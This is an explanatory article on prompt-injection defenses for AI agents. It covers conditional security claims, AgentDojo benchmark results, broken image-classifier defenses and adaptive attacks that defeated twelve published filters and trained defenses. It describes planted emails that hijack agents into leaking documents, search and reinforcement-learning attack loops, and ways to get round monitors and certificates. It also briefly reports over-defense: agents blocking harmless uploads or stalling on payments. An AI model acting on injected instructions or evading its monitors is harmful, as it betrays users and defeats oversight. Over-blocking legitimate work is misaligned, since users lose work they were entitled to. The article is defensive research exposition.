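# Conditional Security Claims in AI Agent Defenses and How Their Assumptions Fail

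## What a defense paper claims, and on what conditions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for a person, for example by sending email, editing files, making payments or operating a browser. A stranger can try to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, counted 41 papers proposing defenses against such attacks by October 2025. Papers in this literature often report near-zero attack success. Such a report can be accurate and still leave open how safe the agent would be in an ordinary office, because the result depends on conditions such as who the attacker is or which data the defense treats as trustworthy. Some of these conditions appear in the paper, but others are part of the test setup and were never written down.

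### An inbox with a planted message

An agent works in a loop. The developer supplies standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user supplies a request. The model then produces a tool call, which is a request to one tool with its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and a body. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the output to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. Then the loop repeats. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike most programs, doesn't keep separate channels for different kinds of input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool's output all share one context, with only separator marks between them.

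Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's inbox, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward confidential documents to an outside address. The assistant calls the tool that reads mail, and the message enters the context with all the others. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool call sends the documents to that address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else, without ever talking to the agent.

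OpenAI gives almost the same example for its own browser agent, as the technology news site ITPro reported. In another OpenAI demonstration, described by the security news site CyberScoop, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent clicks and types inside the browser as its user would. An attacker who hijacks it can therefore do roughly what the user can.

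The attack works because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that attempts to mark text as one or the other impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. It proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can induce to misuse its authority.

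### Two families of defense

Model-side defenses rely on a model to resist or recognize the injection. A filter may screen each email before the agent reads it, a prompt may mark the email as untrusted or repeat the user's request after it, or further training may teach the model to prefer the user's instructions over anything it finds in data. Wang and colleagues count 25 of the 41 papers at this level, where the defense acts on the text or on the model itself. In the inbox, success means that the filter removes the planted message, or that the model reads it and keeps summarizing. These defenses are mostly easy to add to an existing agent, and some of them stop a lot of attacks. But each time, only testing can show whether one of them will stop a sentence that nobody has tried yet. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and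 colleagues, 2026) calls this family "in-band" because the defense works inside the same channel that carries the attack.

External enforcement uses ordinary code outside the model to control what the agent can do. This code, a runtime monitor, compares every tool call with a policy, which is a set of rules about which calls may run and with which arguments. The user asked for a summary, so the policy permits reading mail but blocks the call that forwards documents, even if the model followed the attacker's instruction. Some monitors also check the provenance of the data in a call (where it came from and what has happened to it since) and a trust label that marks its source as trusted or not. Narisetty and colleagues, who call this family "out-of-band", trace it to the reference monitor of 1970s computer security, a component that must check every access, resist tampering and stay small enough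 for people to verify. The boundary with model-side defense is blurred because several of the 16 remaining papers in the survey use a second language model to write the policy or judge the calls. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) objects that such a monitor sits outside the agent but still reads text that the attacker may have shaped. In every design, the guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. With external enforcement, that base includes the policy and the labels as well as the monitor's code.

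### What the tests count

Many of these papers evaluate their defenses on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated workplaces: an office suite, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 cases. The four workplaces together have 97 tasks and 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's text appears somewhere a third party could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email or a web page. After the agent runs, a short piece of code checks what changed in the simulated environment, such as whether money moved or an email went to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language-model judge because an injection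 that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was met. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and papers report it both with and without an attack under way. An ASR without a utility figure is close to meaningless, since an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested a coding agent in a sandbox with no network access and observed no harm from any attack. In the same sandbox, only 6 of 8 harmless runs were completed in one experiment and 12 of 24 in another, because the rest needed to upload something. Blocking legitimate work to stop attacks is called over-defense.

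Results are not always comparable across papers, even when the benchmark has the same name. AgentDojo has grown, and *SecOPD* (2026) ran a version with 949 cases, 560 of them in the office suite. Papers also define utility differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task under attack as solved only if the attack had no side effects, whereas *SecOPD* describes utility as plain task success, so a run in which the agent pays both the user's bill and the attacker can count towards both utility and ASR.

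### If, and only if stated, then

A defense paper makes a conditional claim: if assumptions A1 through An all hold, then property P holds. P is typically something like "no planted instruction leads to a tool call that the user did not authorize". *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), which concerns audit records, offers a usable template for stating such claims. It recommends asking which property has support, by which mechanism, under which assumptions and against which threat, rather than whether a system is verifiable in general.

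Few papers are that explicit, though some come close. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) attaches eight numbered assumptions to its main theorem. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), on checking an agent's authority at the moment an action takes effect, needs only three conditions: the policy declares every relevant fact, every protected effect passes through the checkpoint, and the checkpoint makes and carries out its decision in one indivisible step.

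A false assumption removes the reason the paper gave for believing P, but P may still be true by luck or for some other reason. For example, P held without any defense when Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo's office suite. No attack succeeded; the model read the planted instruction and went on answering the user's question.

A defense's assumption can be false more often than attacks succeed, and the two rates are easy to confuse. In one defense tested in AgentDojo, the model chooses the tools it needs before reading any outside data, then loses access to the others. An agent summarizing an inbox, for example, keeps the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. The defense assumes, among other things, that the tools needed for the task are not enough to carry out the attack. AgentDojo reports that this assumption was false in 17%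 of its cases, but the overall attack success rate was 7.5%. Even if every successful attack fell within that 17%, more than half of the attacks there must have failed.

### Stated, silent and out of scope

The conditions a paper states usually appear under the heading "threat model". For example, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user, the model, the software that runs the tool calls and any installed defense as trusted, and everything that tools return as possibly hostile. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the agent's design, while the attacker in *AutoDojo* does not know which defense is running. Because these assumptions are stated, readers can dispute them, and a company deploying the defense can check whether they match its own situation.

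Unstated assumptions are harder to find. The most common may be that a low attack success rate is due to the defense. Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's stock attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense installed, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Any defense tested on that model with that attack will look effective even if it does nothing. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that the stock attack failed against every tested model on ten AgentDojo tasks, while other text planted in the same records got them to act. Even for an undefended model, a zero on the stock attack is therefore weak evidence that it resists other injected text.

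The system prompt can have the same effect unintentionally. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default prompt, but the run records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail. The benchmark counts a run as secure when the agent stops to ask a question, because the attacker has received no money. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act, which reduced this inaction and made the test harder.

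AgentDojo also ends each test when the task ends. *Bad Memory* (2026) observes that the benchmark therefore can't detect an instruction that an agent stores in its memory on Monday and follows on Thursday. Wang and colleagues criticize benchmarks in general for using tasks that are mostly complete as the user wrote them, so that a defense that discards everything it finds in the environment loses little utility in the test. It would lose much more with a user who says "do whatever is on my to-do list".

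Detecting a leak also depends on an assumption about the form in which the data will leave. Singh and Srinivasa planted a dummy secret in the agent's files and scanned outgoing data for it. In one set of 72 runs, their scanner missed three disclosures because the secret had left in a form that the scanner did not recognize. They found the misses by decoding the saved data afterwards, and published them. Without that check, they would have unknowingly reported a lower harm rate.

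Papers also declare some harms out of scope, and these remain possible even when every assumption holds. For example, a planted email might make the agent's summary false without changing its tool calls, so that the user believes an invoice is overdue and pays it by hand. The agent makes no unauthorized call, and Narisetty and colleagues note that a monitor of actions does not prevent this. They also list side channels as out of scope, in which information leaks through the pattern of permitted actions. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their policy allows is the one the user wanted. All 41 defenses in the survey protect integrity (the agent does only what it should), 17 also protect confidentiality, and none protects availability, so none covers an attack that only traps the agent in an endless loop.

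Whether a condition is listed as an assumption or as an exclusion from scope is partly a matter of presentation. Singh and Srinivasa exclude attackers who adapt to the defense, a compromised measuring system, and exploits of the operating system's kernel. This is logically the same as assuming that none of these occur, but a reader who skims the exclusions will take away a bigger claim than Singh and Srinivasa made.

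### The arithmetic of an assumption that mostly holds

Suppose that the assumptions hold in a share h of cases. The overall breach rate is then a weighted average:

overall breach rate = h × (rate when the assumptions hold) + (1 − h) × (rate when they do not)

If a defense has a breach rate of 0 when its assumptions hold and 0.9 when they fail, then with h = 0.95 its overall breach rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. All of these breaches occur in cases that the paper's result does not cover, so improving the mechanism cannot lower the rate. That would take a higher h or a second defense for those cases. The same equation applies to AgentDojo's tool-choosing defense, where h = 0.83 and the overall rate is 7.5%. If we generously assume that no attack succeeded where the assumption held, this implies a breach rate of about 44% where it did not.

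The share h has to be a share of attacks, not of all messages. Even if 95% of a company's email carries the correct trust label, h may be far below 0.95, because an attacker who finds out which kind of message gets the wrong label will send that kind.

Several assumptions are less likely to all hold than any one of them. If a defense needs five, each holds 95% of the time, and they fail independently, then all five hold 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. If the breach rate is again 0.9 whenever at least one fails, the overall breach rate rises from 4.5% with one assumption to about 20% with five. Each assumption would have to hold about 99% of the time for all five to hold 95% of the time. Independence is a guess, and the 77% would change if the failures were related. It would be 95% if the five always failed together, as they might in one badly configured system, and 75% if no two ever failed at once,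 so the figure for independence is close to the worst case.

Five assumptions recur across these defenses: the attacker does not adapt to the defense, trust labels are correct, stored records are intact, the policy is right and stays right, and every action goes through the check. The following sections examine them one at a time.

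## Image-classifier defenses that were later broken

Researchers have been defending image classifiers against deliberate manipulation for more than a decade, and others have retested many of the published defenses. The results give some idea of how far a near-zero attack success rate can rise under a determined attack. Some of these defenses also come with mathematical proofs, which makes them the closest parallel to a conditional claim about an agent.

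### Small changes to a picture

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a label, such as "truck" or "cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier now mislabels it. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, contains 32-by-32-pixel color pictures in ten classes. Each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

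Researchers define "slightly" by limiting the distance between the original list and the altered one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes the common distance measures. L0 is the number of changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number. A typical limit on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets the attacker change every color value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

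A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging changes the limit allows. Pictures it gets wrong without any attack also lower robust accuracy, so the figure combines what agent papers report separately as ASR and utility.

Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following a gradient. They choose a loss L, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong, and compute its gradient ∇L. For each of the 3,072 numbers, the gradient gives the direction and the rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Starting from the original picture x, they then repeat one step many times:

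x ← P(x + η∇L(x))

Here η is the step size, and P replaces any picture outside the limit with the nearest one inside it. Researchers call this projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires full access to the network, including its weights, and most of the defenses below were claimed to withstand an attacker with that access (the "white-box" setting).

### Ten detectors

By 2017, many attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject those images instead. Carlini and Wagner retested ten of these detectors, from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector. All ten failed against attacks tailored to each detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets.

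One of the ten defenses trained the network to put adversarial pictures into an extra class of their own. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the pictures from an attacker who did not know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the defended network, and it succeeded every time, with the average L2 change rising only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either, because an attacker could train a similar network on different data and attack that one. The resulting pictures fooled the real network 98% of the time.

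Another detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial pictures. The difference came from the borders of MNIST pictures, although it had looked like a basic property of adversarial examples. The border pixels of a natural digit are almost always exactly zero, and the usual attacks happened to change them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank border. The detector had depended on an unstated assumption that attacks would change blank border pixels.

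Carlini and Wagner's own first attempt sometimes failed as well. One detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures from their first tailored attack. That attack failed because its loss was badly scaled, and they got past the detector only after replacing the loss with a different one. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have reported that the defense was fairly useful and cited an adaptive attack as evidence.

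### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that such false successes often occur because the defense deprives the attacker of a usable gradient. They examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on this effect, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

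Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how this happens. Before a picture reaches the network, the defense replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, one digit for each threshold. With ten levels, 0.62 and 0.66 both become six ones and four zeros. If an attacker raises 0.62 by a thousandth, the row doesn't change, so the network's output and the loss don't change either, and the gradient is zero. The same is true everywhere except at the thresholds, where the row jumps and no gradient exists. PGD therefore has no direction in which to change the picture, so it stays where it started and finds no adversarial picture.

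But the attacker may change each value by up to 0.031, so 0.62 can become 0.589, which is encoded as five ones and five zeros. Changes within the limit can therefore alter what the network receives, and some combinations of them flip the label. The adversarial pictures are still as close to the originals as before, and the defense has only disabled one method of finding them.

To find them, Athalye and colleagues left the real encoding in place whenever they computed the network's output. When they computed the gradient, they substituted a smooth function of roughly the same shape, with a ramp in place of each step. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many iterations it leads to an adversarial picture. The approximation doesn't make the result any less valid, because the attacker checks the final picture against the real, unmodified defense. Many other defenses clean up a picture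 with some function g before passing it to a classifier f. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can simply compute gradients as if g did nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Thermometer encoding's designers tested it with an attack they had built themselves. Under that attack, a network kept 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with both the encoding and adversarial training (training on adversarial pictures). Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 0% and 30%. A network with adversarial training and no encoding kept about half its accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. The network with both defenses had been trained only against the designers' weaker attack.

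Randomness can also hide a gradient. One ImageNet defense randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers had called it "computationally impossible" for an attack to account for many of these random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The original thermometer results contained a warning sign. Adversarial pictures made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can, so the white-box attack must have been malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list several such checks. For example, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture.

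### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers responded by testing defenses more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they took from three leading conferences, even though almost all of these defenses had passed adaptive tests. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

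The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Defenders often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one. One of the thirteen defenses was designed to mask gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown how to get around gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied, but this is not a failure rate for the whole field, because they picked defenses that illustrated distinct ideas rather than a random sample. They did keep every defense they had first selected, whatever the outcome. The defenders agreed that the attacks worked in all cases but one, where nobody replied.

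Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that did not depend on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The others are FAB, an existing gradient-based attack, and the Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so can get past a defense that masks gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

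Gradient masking can also happen by accident. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the standard loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's decisions. For one CIFAR-10 model, this rescaling alone made the measurement of robustness far more accurate.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Croce and Hein don't really disagree, since they present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense. AutoAttack computes new attack images for every network, but it uses the same procedure however the defense works. It has still remained the standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the field's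 main public leaderboard.

### A proof with a radius

A failed attack never rules out a better one. Certified defenses try to settle the matter by computing, for a given picture, a radius within which no change at all can alter the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for networks of any size. Their method makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and answers with the most common label. Suppose the top label comes up with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB. The answer then stays the same for every picture within L2 distance

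R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture could move each color value by about 5 steps out of 255.

The proof depends on overlap. If an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and for a small δ the old and new clouds largely coincide. The worst possible classifier makes its few errors exactly where the shifted cloud gains most weight. When there are only two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that even this classifier still gives the original label with probability

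Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a shift of length 1.0 leaves a probability of Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, which is still a majority. At 1.16 the probability falls to 50% and the guarantee ends. The theorem assumes nothing about how the network works internally, and pA and pB alone do not guarantee any larger radius.

The theorem also requires that the change be within R in L2 distance, that the noise be Gaussian, and that pA be a valid lower bound. In practice, this bound comes from sampling, typically with 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error. The theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same, and that label may be wrong. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of pictures, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At radius 3.0, the best figure was 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of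 44%.

### Getting around a true theorem

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents an attack that exceeds the theorem's distance limit. The attack makes changes that are large in L2 distance but smooth and nearly colorless, like a soft shadow, so the picture still looks natural. It searches for an altered picture that the classifier mislabels along with all the pictures near it. The defense then issues a correct certificate for the wrong label, because the classifier gives that label to every picture within the certified radius. In one example, the classifier labels a black swan "hook" with a large certified radius.

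On CIFAR-10, the spoofed certificates had a larger average radius than those of natural pictures at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, their average radius was larger only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. At σ = 1.0 it was 0.64, against 1.04 for natural pictures, so a large certificate was still some evidence that a picture was natural. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a different certified defense, which bounds how far a small L∞ change can spread through the network. For changes of up to 8/255, nine small models correctly labeled and certified an average of about 28% of natural pictures, and wrongly labeled and certified about 33% of the attack pictures.

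Certificates can even help an attacker. A certified radius marks a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker can skip it. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses this information and found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

Rounding errors can also invalidate these guarantees. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round results to limited precision. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial images just inside the computed radius, where none should exist. They found them for 15.8% of the digit images they attacked on an ordinary small network, and for up to 21% on MNIST under randomized smoothing, whose stated chance of error was 0.1%.

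Part of this comes from rounding in the measured size of the attacker's change. For simple linear classifiers, the highest success rate on MNIST fell from 23% to 0.16% when Jin and colleagues counted only attacks whose exact size was within the radius. The errors are often tiny, such as in the 13th decimal place, and an attacker gains little from being just inside a radius instead of just outside. Still, subtracting a small safety margin is not a sound repair, because the error can grow with model size. Jin and colleagues instead computed with ranges that are certain to contain the true value, and used the low end of the resulting radius. This reduced the attack's success rate against random linear classifiers to zero.

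The gap is more serious when the person who builds the classifier is dishonest. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that recognizes the rounding pattern that noise leaves on particular pictures. Smoothing certified it at radius 3 on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures they tried, although each had an adversarial example within distance 1. A company could use such a classifier to pass a safety inspection. For ordinary classifiers, the paper found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and its corrected ones, which take almost no extra computation.

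Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, extended the point from smoothing to programs that mathematically verify a network's robustness. The order of additions can change a rounded sum. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such details of the machine running them and change their behavior in response. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

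### What survived

Adversarial training held up best. In the version from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the trainer runs PGD against the current network at every step, then trains the network to label the resulting pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims. They measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 limit, while most rival defenses fell below 10%. The other defense that survived their review was a variant of the same idea. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at half that limit, and the retest found 15%.

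Progress since then has been slow. A 2019 model on RobustBench reaches 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard reaches 75.28%, and that none of the 98 models there was newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network with the same architecture first. So even on small pictures in ten classes, with the attack's limit known in advance, the best classifier still fails on about one picture in four. These accuracy figures are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could only lower them.

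Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The 75.28% model labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Bunzel puts the average loss across the 98 models at 12 percentage points against that best model, or 7.6 points against undefended networks of the same or similar architecture. Average robust accuracy is 32% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 47% on ImageNet at half the usual limit. This protection is also conditional, because training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured by other distances.

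### Where the comparison with agents is weak

All of these results depend on a distance limit that attackers and defenders agreed on. A planted email has no such limit, because the attacker can write whatever text works, at any length, without staying close to an original message. Adversarial training then has no well-defined region to search for bad cases, and a certificate has no obvious radius. For model-side defenses, this makes the agent problem harder than the image problem on which most defenses failed.

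External enforcement has no real equivalent in image classification. A classifier outputs only a label, and no simple rule outside the network can determine whether "cat" is correct. With an agent, a monitor can enforce a rule that blocks a tool call whatever the model has read, and an attacker can't get past that rule by computing better gradients.

The certificates are the better comparison for that kind of defense. Ghiasi and colleagues found a harmful picture that the theorem did not cover, so the theorem itself still held. An attacker who faces a correct monitor can likewise look for a harmful action that the policy allows, or for data with the wrong trust label. A machine-checked proof about an agent's monitor, like a proof about a network in exact arithmetic, applies to the deployed system only as far as the running program matches the mathematical model.

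## The assumption that the attacker does not adapt

AgentDojo's stock attack is a template disguised as an important message from the user, and the benchmark fills in a different goal for each case. A defense that stops it in all 629 cases has passed more or less the same test 629 times. A filter can do that by recognizing the template's wording, in which case the result gives very little evidence of how it would handle different wording.

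Let s(a) be the share of cases in which attack method a succeeds against the defended agent. A static test reports s(a₀) for one method a₀, which someone fixed in advance. An attacker who can choose among a set A of methods gets the best of them:

adaptive ASR = maximum of s(a) over all a in A

If A includes a₀, the static ASR is a lower bound on the adaptive ASR, but not an upper bound. The size of A depends on the attacker's knowledge, number of attempts and computing power. An adaptive ASR is therefore also conditional, and two adaptive tests of the same defense can give very different figures.

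### How an attacker adapts

Most adaptive attacks on language models follow the same loop, described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores each one against the defended agent, and uses the most promising to write the next batch.

With the inbox assistant, the attacker might set up a copy of the agent with the same defense installed. A filter deletes the first planted email. The second gets past the filter, but the model ignores it. For the third, the attacker keeps whatever got the second through and adds a better reason to forward the documents. The attacker can continue this way, without understanding why the defense fails, until an email works or the budget runs out.

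Scoring candidate attacks is the hard part of the search. If the attacker learns only that two candidates failed, they can't tell which came closer, and the search is close to guessing. Nasr and colleagues had a separate language model read the agent's output and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. These scores can be misleading. In one experiment, the attacking model found that repeating a string many times raised its score, although the higher score wasn't useful evidence about the defense. So the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

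For image classifiers, the gradient gave attackers a reliable score that took little compute. Text is harder to attack because it can't be changed by tiny amounts, so replacing one word can alter the model's behavior completely or not at all. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that rewrite the text directly.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

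Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, ran this loop against twelve published defenses and presented the work at USENIX Security 2026. Two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection.

"The Attacker Moves Second" used four kinds of attacker. The gradient attack, GCG, works out which word fragments would most improve the injection if swapped in, tries a batch of these swaps and keeps the best. The paper used it only against the defense RPO. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that writes injections and whose weights change according to how well the injections score. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The search attacker uses a language model to rewrite the best earlier candidates, with up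 to 800 queries per case. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers also had a lot of information about the defenses. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense. When the defense was a filter, the search attacker received the filter's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, rather than how much computing power it takes to break. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day of computation on a GPU cluster isn't secure in the cryptographic sense.

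The table gives their search results on 80 AgentDojo cases. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Protect AI and PIGuard are small classifiers for detecting injections, and Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

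| Defense | Utility (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Stock attack ASR (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search ASR (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search ASR (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
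| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the stock attack had a 0% success rate with or without a defense, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced even the stock attack's success rate.

These search figures give the share of cases in which at least one of up to 800 queries succeeded, not the share of queries that succeeded. Most successful attacks succeeded early. The median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

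The other results were similar. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's stock attack in its original evaluation, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection, and treats failure as a sign of injection. It reportedly missed almost nothing in its original evaluation. The new attack got past it every time by redefining the terms of the assigned task without disrupting the secret-word check.

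Attacks on MELON suggest that knowing the defense's design helps an attacker, but that most of the attacks can succeed without it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defense. It had found by chance injections that worked only when the user's real request was present. With full knowledge of MELON's design, the search targeted such injections directly and reached 95%.

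Human contestants collectively broke all 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both they and the search attacked, while the search broke 69%. The humans had an advantage, because up to several hundred people tried each combination and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

All twelve are model-side defenses. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside data, such as the tool-choosing defense in AgentDojo, because the attack was certain to fail in most of the selected cases. They also say that such defenses suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. The results are therefore strong evidence against model-side defenses but almost none about external enforcement.

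### Retests with a narrower focus

Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) tested eight defenses, including filters, warnings in the prompt and further training. The attacker had full access to the model and the defense, and used variants of GCG tailored to each defense. The ASR was above 50% against every defense. On the agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the original attack had worked only 9% of the time with no defense, far less often than the adapted attacks worked against a defended agent. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of those adapted to both the detector and the other agent, which was based on Vicuna-7B. The study used 100 test cases and two small models that are now old, and it did not measure utility.

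*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025) retested StruQ and its successor SecAlign, which both train the model to ignore instructions in the part of the input marked as data. The original tests mainly used one injected request, to print a fixed phrase. In those tests, the GCG attack's success was 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign, on a scale from 0 to 1.

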